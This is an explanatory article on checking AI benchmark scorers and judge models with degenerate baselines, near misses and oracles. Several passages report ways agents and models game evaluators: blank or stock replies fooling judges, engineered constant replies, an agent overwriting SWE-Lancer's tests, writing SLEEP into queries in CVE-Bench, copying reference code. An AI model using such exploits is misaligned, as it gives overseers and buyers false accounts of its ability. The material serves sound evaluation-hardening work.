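It is unclear whether anyone has repaired the validator. The benchmark's home page, Fujitsu's *FieldWorkArena* (2025), lists four updates, none of which mentions the scoring. The last, in August 2025, corrected ambiguous wording in the queries. However, Fujitsu keeps the evaluation software on GitHub, and a repair there might not appear on the list.

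Fujitsu suggests that companies consult the benchmark's leaderboard to choose an AI system. A validator that passes everything can't help them choose, because good and bad agents would all get full marks. The Berkeley finding doesn't show that any published score was wrong, though, since those scores may have been produced with a different version of the code or another way of checking the answers.

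### The 100-question test under five scoring rules

The invented test shows which baselines expose which faults. Each column of the table shows the results of a different scorer on the same outputs. The strict scorer accepts only "Answer:" followed by the correct letter, with no other text. The next takes the first standalone option letter as the answer, and the third looks for the correct letter standing alone anywhere in the output. The fourth accepts any character. The last is the strict scorer, except that it chooses a random letter for each output it cannot parse. The oracle always replies in the required format with the correct letter.

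| System | Strict format | First standalone letter | Correct letter anywhere | Any character | Strict, random letter if unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo model | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Modal-letter model | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Empty output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Single full stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The echo model scores 40 in the second column because the prompt lists the options in order, so the first standalone letter is always A. The scores of 25 are averages.

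No single baseline exposes every fault. The echo model exposes the most, because it gets unearned credit under all four lax rules. But it scores zero under the strict rule, so it misses the uneven answer key that gives the modal-letter model 40. The modal-letter model has the same score in four of the five columns, so the only lax scorer it reveals is the one that accepts any character. The empty output reveals only the random letters and misses the scorer that accepts any character, which is the worst in the table. The full stop detects that scorer but not the two that search for letters.

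Comparing the baselines' scores also helps to locate a fault. If the echo model scores 100, the scorer might be searching for the correct letter or accepting everything. The baseline that outputs only a full stop would score zero in the first case and 100 in the second.

The oracle scores 100 in every column, so an evaluator who ran only the positive control would find nothing wrong with any of these scorers. Checking only the floor would also miss the faults in the first-letter and random-letter rules. The floor is 40 under both, the same as under the strict scorer, because the modal-letter model already scores 40. To notice these faults, the evaluator has to compare each baseline with its own expected score.

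### Breaking the scorer on purpose

A baseline score of zero is evidence that the scoring rule rejects degenerate replies only if the baseline ran properly. The script might crash before it sends a reply, or the pipeline might discard its outputs as invalid, and either failure can be recorded as a zero. The check that flags high baseline scores may also be faulty, for example because someone typed its threshold as 400 per cent instead of 40.

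To rule this out, the evaluator replaces the scorer with one that gives full marks to any output containing at least one character, then runs the baselines again. On the 100-question test, the echo model and the full stop should rise from 0 to 100 and the modal-letter model from 40 to 100, while the empty output stays at 0. If the checks don't flag the higher scores, the checks are faulty. The evaluator then restores the original scorer and confirms that the scores return to their expected values.

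Software engineers use a similar method, mutation testing, to find out how good a set of tests is. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set it out in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and runs the same tests on all of them. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program. A mutant that survives points to an error the tests would miss, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does.

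In terms of mutation testing, the scorer is the program, the baselines and the oracle are its tests, and the four lax rules in the table are mutants of the strict scorer. A check that is triggered only when the floor rises above 40 detects two of them, the rule that looks for the correct letter anywhere and the rule that accepts any character. Comparing every baseline with its expected score detects all four.

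The comparison also shows why one broken scorer isn't enough. DeMillo and colleagues argued that tests sensitive enough to catch small errors would usually catch larger ones too, which they called the coupling effect. Accepting any character is a very large error. Catching it confirms that the baselines can detect a faulty scorer, but the coupling effect doesn't imply that they would catch a subtle error. An evaluator should therefore test the baselines on several altered scorers, including some that differ from the original by a single line. Chen did this for an agent benchmark by planting grader defects.

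Degenerate baselines cannot detect some small scoring errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a scheduling task in WorkArena++, a set of office tasks that agents carry out in a web browser. The instructions allow at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the validator allowed up to 24. Changing a 1 to a 24 is a typical mutation in mutation testing, which introduces small errors into code to see whether tests catch them. An agent that did nothing or typed only a full stop would still fail the task, because it would produce no schedule.

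The audit exposed the error with a near miss, a schedule that left a two-hour gap but met every other requirement. The validator accepted it, as it did a control schedule with a one-hour gap. A near miss takes more work to build than a degenerate baseline because its author has to know what a correct answer looks like and then make exactly one part of it wrong.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses the same approach to look for unwanted changes. WorkArena's verifier checks whether the fields named in the task have the right values, and relies on a separate warning flag to detect changes anywhere else. The study compares a correct run, which serves as the positive control, with two edited versions in which the agent also fills in a field the task never mentioned. The agent fills in this extra field before the others in one version and after them in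 the other.

Near misses can test a judge model too. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, requires an empty delivery to score near zero and a fabricated one that looks complete to score clearly below real runs.

### Scorers that reject correct answers

A scorer can also be so strict that even the oracle fails. Suppose the answer key for the 100-question test stores its letters in lower case, and the scorer compares them exactly with the model's capitals. It then marks every output wrong. The echo model, the empty output and the full stop all score zero, as they should, so these three baselines make the scorer look sound. The other two expose the fault, because the oracle scores zero instead of 100 and the modal-letter model scores zero instead of an expected 40.

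The oracle catches this error because it affects every answer. The oracle can miss errors that affect only some ways of writing an answer, as in Chen's experiment. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes such a case in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. One question asks for an amount of tax, and a model answered $259,487.13 where the reference answer is $259,487. The scorer accepts amounts within about 10 per cent of the reference, but it deletes every full stop before it reads the number, so it read 25,948,713 and marked the answer wrong. When the audit kept the decimal point, the answer passed.

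An oracle that returned "$259,487" would have passed, since that answer has no decimal point to remove. The same line of code can also let a wrong answer pass. It turns $2,594.87, a hundredth of the correct amount, into 259,487. Testing with an empty output, a full stop or a perfect copy of the reference would not reveal either error.

According to *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, a task's official tests should require only what the prompt asks for, and its reference solution should do everything the prompt asks for. If the reference solution fails the tests, the two contradict each other and neither can serve as a standard. Builders of the audited benchmarks largely rule this out by running the reference solution before they release a task. But that check can't detect tests that require something the prompt never mentioned. The reference solution may happen to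 meet the extra requirement, while a model that did everything in the prompt fails.

Such faults are more common among tasks that look difficult, because selecting tasks for low pass rates also selects those that nobody can pass. To build Harbor-Index, a set of hard agent tasks, Terminal-Bench started with 6,627 candidates and kept the 1,311 that leading models solved in at most a third of their trials. An AI auditor reduced these to 307, and human reviewers then rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one task, the verifier checked for labels and log messages whose wording the instructions never gave. In another benchmark, the simulation never produced the events that the agent was supposed to respond to, so every attempt ran out of time.

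The reviewers closed loopholes that let agents pass without doing the work, and relaxed a check that had failed correct agents for doing harmless steps in a different order. A judge model then reviewed 1,414 runs on the finished set. It found nine where an agent had gamed the verifier, and 39 where a fault in the verifier or the infrastructure had caused the agent to fail wrongly. Fixing one kind of fault can introduce the other. The evaluator should therefore rerun the degenerate baselines after loosening a scorer, and rerun the oracle with several acceptable wordings after tightening one.

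## Judge models and answers without content

When answers are free text, many evaluators replace the fixed scoring rule with a judge model. The judge receives the question, the reply and usually a reference answer, and marks the reply as correct or incorrect. It can accept "quicksilver" as a correct answer to the metals question.

A judge model's mistakes are harder to find than those of a scorer written in code. Someone who reads the scorer's code can see that it deletes every full stop and work out which answers it will misread. A judge's verdict depends on billions of learned weights and the wording of a prompt, so the evaluator has to test it on replies and count its errors.

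The form of a reply can also change the verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors by automatic graders, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a grader that scores each step of a solution. When they rephrased the model's responses, 43 per cent of its gain in score disappeared.

Five trivial replies make a reasonable first test of a judge.

| Reply | Likely fault if the judge accepts it |
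|---|---|
| Empty text | The judge is grading something else in its prompt, such as the reference answer |
| One punctuation mark | The same, in a pipeline that removes empty replies before the judge sees them |
| An opening phrase with nothing after it | The judge gives credit for the look of an answer |
| The question repeated | The judge gives credit for staying on the topic |
| One constant reply to every prompt | The judge does not compare the reply with the question |

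### Blank replies and stock openings

Evidence on the first three of these replies came from a failed training run. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge that decided its rewards. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became bare openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

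Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten replies: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the reply, and had to answer yes or no. None of the replies contains an answer, so every "yes" is a false positive. The table shows how often five general-purpose judges accepted four of the replies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column gives the average acceptance rate for all ten replies over five test sets.

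| Judge | Blank space | Full stop | Colon | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 85.8% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 87.6% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 12.3% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 3.7% | 16.9% | 37.3% | 6.0% |

The rates also depended heavily on the test set and the particular reply. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7 per cent of the replies without content on a set of mixed subjects and 28.2 per cent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. o1 accepted 17.6 per cent on GSM8K but 0.4 per cent on AIME. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8 per cent of problems in another mathematics set but a full stop on only 1.3 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs to try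 several trivial replies on the actual test rather than rely on a rate measured on a different one.

Measuring agreement with humans on ordinary answers, the usual way to validate a judge, would not have revealed this problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the replies without content, even though its verdicts on 500 ordinary answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with human verdicts, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. Ordinary answers nearly always attempt the question, so good agreement on them is weak evidence of how a judge will treat replies that don't.

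Larger judges can have higher false-positive rates. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and agreed well with human verdicts, but the rates were higher at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but it was of little use as a judge because its kappa with human verdicts was only 0.10. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, the 72-billion model's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but the 7-billion model's rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

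Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics than for general reasoning. On GSM8K, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted answers without content fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. The change may help because a judge that sees a question beside its reference answer sometimes checks whether those two match and overlooks the reply. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, and a judge often needs the question to assess that kind of answer.

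Zhao and colleagues mainly propose training the judge on empty openings. They had a model write worked solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 existing verdicts and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. The smaller model accepted the ten test replies 0.1 per cent of the time on average and 2.9 per cent in the worst case, and its agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.90. Most of this improvement may have come from the existing verdicts, though. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on those verdicts alone, averaged 1.1 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for the model without that training. The fragments seem to have helped mainly with the worst case, which was 11.5 per cent for the earlier judge.

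Using several judges is less of a safeguard than it might seem. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

All the judges in the table are at least a year old, and newer ones make few mistakes on ordinary material. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that, with the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 was 100 per cent accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 96.8 per cent accurate. The prompt still mattered a lot for some judges. GPT-5.6 Terra made one error with the basic prompt and 41 with a long one, and in all of these it seems to have been too strict. As the Qwen judge shows, high accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't establish how a judge treats a blank one. It is unclear whether anyone has published a repeat of the blank-reply test on judges released in 2026.

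### Plain and engineered constant replies

The best-known scores for a constant reply come from the 2024 null-model study by Zheng and colleagues, who engineered the reply to exploit the judge model. The judge was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, and the study tested three popular benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto measure how often the judge prefers a model's reply to a reference model's. AlpacaEval 2.0 also adjusts for length, because judges tend to favour longer replies. On MT-Bench, the judge grades each reply from 1 to 10.

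| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered constant, refined by automated search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Engineered constant, written by hand | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Best verified real model in October 2024 | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

Plain constant replies did far worse. On AlpacaEval 2.0, replies that praised themselves, for example as accurate, relevant and complete, had win rates of 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The exploit was also specific to the judge. With two Llama-3 models as judges, the handwritten version won only 2.9 and 0.4 per cent of comparisons. The exploit worked on those models only after the researchers ran a new search against them.

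Different judges may partly explain why these scores are near zero when GPT-4o accepted bare openings on more than half of the GSM8K problems, but the format probably matters too. On AlpacaEval, the judge compares the empty boast with a full reply from a capable model and only has to choose the better one. MT-Bench has no such comparison, so a plain constant reply could do better there. Its scale also starts at 1, so even a reply rated worthless scores above zero.

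### Replies that only promise an answer

Some safety tests ask a judge whether a model has complied with a harmful request. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as harmful only if part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Its set of more than 3,500 prompts paired with replies tests whether judges apply all three conditions. Each request comes with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Of the harmless replies, three are safe, three answer an unrelated request, one repeats the prompt, and one is only an affirmation such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide", with no guide after it.

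GPT-4o judged the replies with four published prompts, three times per reply, and the scores were averaged. It distinguished refusals and warnings from harmful replies well with every prompt, but its scores for empty replies depended on the instructions. With one prompt that used a scale of 1 to 5, replies that only repeated the request averaged 4.66, and irrelevant replies averaged 4.41, taking the highest of the three scores for each request. Both averages were above the 4.01 for one group of harmful replies, which began with a refusal and then complied. With StrongReject, a prompt that instructs the judge to treat irrelevant or unspecific replies as refusals, repetitions averaged 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1.

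The prompt from JailbreakBench, a set of tests for attacks on safety training, includes an explicit instruction to classify bare affirmations as safe, but GPT-4o still gave them an average of 0.961 out of 1. When the request was for help in stealing a neighbour's puppy, a single sentence promising a guide scored 1.000 and a reply that described actual methods scored 0.667. An evaluator therefore has to test whether a judge follows its instructions.

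A simpler measure was better overall at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones, scoring 0.823 out of 1 compared with 0.750 for the best GPT-4o prompt. This measure, a version of ROUGE, counts how many words of a harmful reference reply also occur in the tested reply. It works well on a bare affirmation, which is too short to contain many of the reference's words. But it needs a reference reply for every request, and it may miss harmful replies that are worded differently. Yang and colleagues used word-based measures to select 300 training examples for a judge, which then outperformed the existing measures and judges on their test.

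### Code that cannot run

A judge can also overlook a fault in answers that do have content. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 Python problems, comparing Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two further trained versions, one rewarded according to test results and the other according to a judge model's verdicts. In the first run, 0.42 per cent of each trained version's answers were empty or had invalid Python syntax. In the second, this rose to 63.04 per cent for the version trained on tests and 66.90 per cent for the version trained on verdicts. The original model's rate barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40 per cent.

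The judge's headline score hardly reflected the change. For the version trained on verdicts, it fell from 96.67 to 93.95 per cent. This score, Pass@32, is the estimated chance that the judge approves at least one of 32 attempts at a problem, so it can be high even when most of the answers are bad. If a judge had a 10 per cent chance of accepting each worthless attempt, independently of the others, a system with no ability would score 1 − 0.9³² = 96.6 per cent.

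The judge's individual verdicts were also poor. It approved 83.35 per cent of that version's valid answers and 60.56 per cent of the invalid ones. Because invalid answers were so common, they made up 59.49 per cent of the answers it approved.

Nearly all of the version's invalid answers had a misplaced closing bracket, often a single extra one. A lenient human marker might give such an answer credit for the right method, and the judge may have done something similar. But a score for working code shouldn't include programs that can't start, and none of the 70,239 invalid answers from the three models passed the tests. Fetanat also added an extra bracket to between 10 and 60 per cent of the original model's answers, and the judge's Pass@32 changed by at most 0.24 points.

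The obvious remedy is to run a syntax check alongside the judge and give no credit to code that fails it. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model scored 97.15 per cent under the judge alone, and the version trained on verdicts scored 96.44 per cent. Adding the syntax check lowered the trained version's score to 66.51 per cent and left the original model's unchanged. When tests ran the code, the original model scored 44.18 per cent and the trained version 28.27 per cent, but these figures are probably too low because many prompts omitted the function name that the tests required.

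Fetanat could not establish why the answers broke. Records of the original model files and settings were incomplete. Both damaged versions came from the same release, so they count as one incident and don't show how often such damage occurs. The judge also scored the two runs separately, so its own behaviour may have changed between them.

### Measuring false acceptance

The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. An evaluator measures it by giving the judge answers known to be wrong, using the same prompt and settings as in the real evaluation, and counting how many it accepts.

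Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, did this for a benchmark that asks models to answer as a writer from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930 might have. For 520 of its 866 questions, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares a model's answer with one from a historical text, without being told which is which. The model passes if the judge prefers its answer or calls a tie.

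Underwood and colleagues measured the judge's false-acceptance rate, f, by replacing the model's answers with known wrong ones. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, since judges can favour a position, and counted a tie or a preference for the wrong answer as a failure. If the judge failed on more than a quarter of a question's trials, they moved that question to a slower scoring method with partial credit. Across the remaining questions, f was 0.027.

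They measured the opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, on 72 questions that had more than one correct historical answer. The judge should have called a tie when it compared two correct answers. Half of its wrong preferences would have made the model fail, which gave a false-rejection rate of 0.042.

The figure of 0.027 is probably slightly too low, because Underwood and colleagues appear to have used the same trials to remove the worst questions and to calculate the rate for the rest. Some questions may have stayed in by luck. Calculating the final rate on fresh wrong answers would avoid this.

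Plausible wrong answers test whether a judge model can detect errors in the subject, while blank replies and stock openings test whether its verdict depends on the reply's content at all. Evaluators should report the false-acceptance rate for each kind separately, since a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. With only 100 independent trials, a judge that rejects every wrong answer could still have a true false-acceptance rate as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

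### How false acceptance raises a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the judge accepts every right answer. The right answers contribute a to the score. The remaining share, 1 − a, is wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction f of it. So

score = a + (1 − a) × f.

| True accuracy | Score if f = 5% | Score if f = 20% | Score if f = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 44% | 72% |
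| 60% | 62% | 68% | 84% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92% | 96% |

When a judge accepts some wrong answers, the weakest models gain most because they give the most wrong answers. A model that is never right scores f, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, so a degenerate baseline's score directly measures f for its own kind of reply. False acceptance also narrows the gaps between models' scores. If f is 60 per cent, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 12.

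An evaluator who knows f can recover a by rescaling the score as for a similarity measure, with f in place of the floor. A score of 44 per cent with f = 20 per cent gives 0.24 / 0.80, or 30 per cent. But the result is sensitive to errors in f. If f could be anywhere from 15 to 25 per cent, the model's accuracy could be from about 25 to 34 per cent.

Judges also reject some correct answers. If g is the false-rejection rate, the score becomes a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × f. One judge in *Checking the Checkers*, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 per cent of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. A perfect model would score about 61 per cent with that judge. Evaluators therefore need to measure g as well as f.

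### Rankings and absolute scores

There is a good case for using judges to rank models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with answer keys, which they hid from the judge, gpt-oss-20b. The judge saw two models' answers to the same question and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. They turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

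On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and the two rankings disagreed about only 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs. The fifth, SimpleQA, is a set of short factual questions, of which the judge itself answered only 4.9 per cent correctly. Its comparisons still ordered 80 per cent of model pairs correctly, compared with about 62 per cent when it marked each answer right or wrong individually. With o3, a much stronger judge, the two methods performed about equally well on SimpleQA.

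Correcting for answer length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own family made little difference to the rankings. This is surprising because in almost 58 per cent of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. One reason is that some models failed to stop after their final answer and repeated text. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs, with o3 as the judge. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the repetition reduced the chance that o3 chose the altered answer from 65 to 29 per cent. When only one answer was right, it had no clear effect. Less accurate models repeated themselves more often, so the judge's bias against repetition happened to help it rank them correctly.

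That helpful link between style and accuracy need not hold for every system. A blank reply or a bare affirmation, for example, contains no repetition. Remeli and Hardt also excluded models that did not exceed a minimum accuracy on each benchmark, and those that often gave no readable answer. They report that this filtering had little effect on their results, but they compared real models rather than trivial systems and did not test models optimised to win comparisons.

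Under the false-acceptance formula, a judge can rank models correctly and still give misleading scores. If f is the same for every model and below 100 per cent, a more accurate model always gets a higher score. But if f is 50 per cent, for example, models with true accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent score 55, 60 and 65 per cent. A reader would wrongly think that each model gets most questions right.

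Even the ranking of models can be wrong if the judge accepts some models' wrong answers more often than others'. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer. One model is right 50 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 5 per cent of its errors. Another is right 40 per cent of the time but writes so fluently that the judge accepts 30 per cent of its errors. The first scores 52.5 per cent and the second 58 per cent.

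A ranking built from comparisons has a further limit, because it has no fixed zero. Remeli and Hardt use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength θ_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i)).

This formula uses only the difference between two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. One model still comes first even if every model in the group is incompetent. Evaluators can make such a ranking easier to interpret by entering a blank reply and a plain constant reply as competitors. If a real model ranks near them, either its replies have little value or the judge can't recognise the value they have.

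## Agents that do nothing

Most agent tasks require a change to some files or a database, so a do-nothing agent earns no credit. But on some tasks the correct result is an unchanged database, so a do-nothing agent gets full marks.

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a booking and refund the ticket, but the ticket is non-refundable. A good agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and tells the customer that no refund is possible. A do-nothing agent never opens the booking. The database ends up the same in both cases, so a scorer that only compares databases gives the do-nothing agent the same score as the agent that correctly refused.

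### Trivial agents on τ-bench

The refund request comes from τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve simulated airline and retail customers while following a written policy. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also searches the agent's messages for required text. The refund task has no required text, so the database comparison alone decides the result.

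Zhu and colleagues found this problem while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who build or use agent tests. The checklist has 43 items, according to ddkang's project summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. The researchers ran two trivial agents on τ-bench.

| Trivial agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the task immediately | 38% | 6.0% |
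| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that did nothing.

The output-everything agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes, because printing data doesn't change the database. It also passes another 2 per cent of airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of retail tasks, where the required text appears word for word in the database. Its score is therefore the floor for both sets of tasks. The agent would be unusable at a real airline because it would show every customer's booking to anyone who asked a question.

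Testing for consistency makes the trivial agents look even better. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes on all k attempts. Both trivial agents do the same thing every time, so their scores don't change with k. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of passing each task would beat them on one attempt but pass only 24 per cent of tasks on all four attempts when k is 4.

Zhu and colleagues describe the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules. It could also count as a failure of outcome validity, since the scorer reports success even though the customer never gets an answer. An evaluator who sees a problem with task validity would change the task, while one who sees a problem with outcome validity would make the scorer check more than the database.

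*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) later reported that an empty trajectory, a record containing no actions, passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3 per cent. The earlier figure of 6.0 per cent would be about seven tasks out of 115. Both papers attribute these passes to tasks that require neither a database change nor any text, so their definitions don't explain the difference. The tasks may have changed between the two studies, but neither paper confirms this. The later count covers only retail tasks, and it is unclear whether later versions of τ-bench fixed the airline tasks, where the problem was much larger.

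The same probe suggests that the scorer works properly when a task does require a change. Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful run through the official scorer, and it got full marks. When they corrupted one of the run's database changes, the score fell to zero. A run that gave a wrong answer instead of the required text also scored zero.

### Empty submissions and scaffolds that do the work

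WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, includes questions with no answer, for which the correct reply is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that its judge model also accepts an empty reply to these questions, and they report a pass rate of 4.4 per cent for an agent that does nothing.

An agent can also get credit for an empty submission on a task that clearly required work. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs on 15 agent benchmarks. They measured score inflation as the score a run got through a shortcut minus the score it would have got without it. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, one empty submission received full marks. Rescoring it with a check for valid submissions gave an inflation of 1.00, the full range of the scale. Shao and colleagues point out that this failure requires no strategy from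 the agent. An agent that crashed or gave up could benefit from it by accident.

A model can also score well while contributing almost nothing if its scaffold, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, does the task. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scaffold retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the records itself. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5.

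The ComtradeBench scorer was also faulty, because it graded the form of a submission and the agent's own account of its work. An empty data file with tidy accompanying records scored about 65 out of 100. Invented data scored 98.7, the same as the correct data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested seven models on one task under both scaffolds and both scoring methods. With the original scaffold, all seven tied, even when the scorer compared their records with the correct ones. When the models had to do the work themselves and the scorer checked the records, their average scores ranged from 0 to 1. An evaluator therefore needs to run a trivial model inside the normal scaffold as well as a do-nothing agent, because the do-nothing agent skips the scaffold's work and would not reveal this fault.

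### The paired check for Terminal-Bench tasks

According to Terminal-Bench's *Task Overview*, a test file checks the final state of the terminal, and the system copies it into the agent's container (an isolated workspace) only after the agent has finished. This stops the agent from reading or altering the tests. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, lacked this protection. It kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 per cent this way without completing any task.

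Before accepting a new task, reviewers can run a do-nothing agent, which must score 0, and the reference solution, which must score 1. Abundant AI, whose criteria are similar but not identical to Terminal-Bench's, describes this pair of runs as an automatic check on every submitted task. Together, the two scores help reviewers locate a fault.

| Do-nothing agent | Reference solution | What to suspect |
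|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No fault that this check can detect |
| 1 | 1 | The tests didn't run, or they require no change |
| 0 | 0 | The environment or the solution is broken, or the tests are too strict |
| 1 | 0 | The tests reward the starting state, or the solution damages something they check |

Abundant AI lists missing or broken dependencies as a common reason that reference solutions fail. If such a fault makes the tests crash, the do-nothing agent still scores 0, as required, and only running the reference solution reveals the problem.

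### What the pair misses

Running a do-nothing agent and the reference solution tests the scorer on only two final states, so a very loose scorer can still pass. Suppose a task asks an agent to write the total value of 10,000 invoices to total.txt, and the test only checks that the file exists. The do-nothing agent creates no file and scores 0, and the reference solution scores 1, but an agent that creates an empty file also scores 1.

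A third trivial agent could create every required file but leave each one as empty as the format allows. This agent would expose the fault here, as it would have in FieldWorkArena's validator, but it wouldn't catch a scorer that accepts any plausible number.

Published audits have found subtler versions of the same fault. The CRUST-Bench task that agents could pass by hard-coding a value would also have passed the paired check, unless its starting state already contained that value. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent uses a SLEEP command to make the database pause, then measures the delay to learn what the database contains. The scorer looked for the command in the database's log but didn't check whether it had run, so agents could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured performance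 by 32.5 percentage points. A do-nothing agent would have scored zero, because it sends no queries.

Sometimes a scorer correctly accepts a result even though the agent hasn't done the work. Terminal-Bench describes a case involving tasks from FeatureBench, in which agents had to write a software feature but each agent's container held a clean copy of the reference code. Stronger models copied it and passed. A scorer that examines only the finished code can't detect this, because the code is correct. The audit team fixed the problem by removing the copy.

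These faults may be common. Bercovich cites an audit of five command-line benchmarks that found that agents could exploit over 15 per cent of tasks, by methods ranging from faking a program's output to altering the computer's standard software libraries. This figure doesn't show how often ordinary agents exploit them. Shao and colleagues examined 52 Terminal-Bench runs already flagged as suspicious and confirmed a problem in four.

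To find these weaknesses before releasing a task, Bercovich recommends telling an agent to cheat and giving it information about the tests. This agent is an adversary rather than a degenerate baseline, and it costs much more to run than a script that does nothing. It makes sense to run the paired check first, since there is little point in having an agent attack a test that already passes everyone.

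### When doing nothing is the right result

The airline refund task would fail the paired check, because the do-nothing agent scores 1 on it. Someone who builds customer service tests could reasonably object that real agents have to refuse some requests, and that a test without such requests would never penalise an agent that refunds every ticket. If every task had to require a change, the test would favour agents that act too readily.

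This is a good reason to keep refusal tasks, but it doesn't justify giving credit for doing nothing. In the refund task, the agent is supposed to check the booking and tell the customer no. The do-nothing agent does neither, and the database is correct at the end only because the agent took no action.

The objection also doesn't make the overall score easier to interpret. Suppose a test has 38 refusal tasks, where the database should stay unchanged, and 62 action tasks, where it should change. These three invented agents show the problem.

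| Agent | Refusal tasks passed (of 38) | Action tasks passed (of 62) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38 | 0 | 38% |
| Acts too readily | 3 | 35 | 38% |
| Checks before acting | 33 | 40 | 73% |

The first two agents have the same total, but a company could use only the second for any work. For the same reason, a score below the floor doesn't prove that an agent is useless. The GPT-4o agent that scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks may have completed many actions but also made changes it should have refused.

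Let u be the share of refusal tasks and s the total score. If an agent passes every refusal task, its success rate on action tasks is (s − u) / (1 − u). If it fails them all, the rate is s / (1 − u). An agent that scores 60 per cent when u = 0.38 could therefore have passed anything from 35 to 97 per cent of the action tasks.

### Distinguishing a refusal from silence

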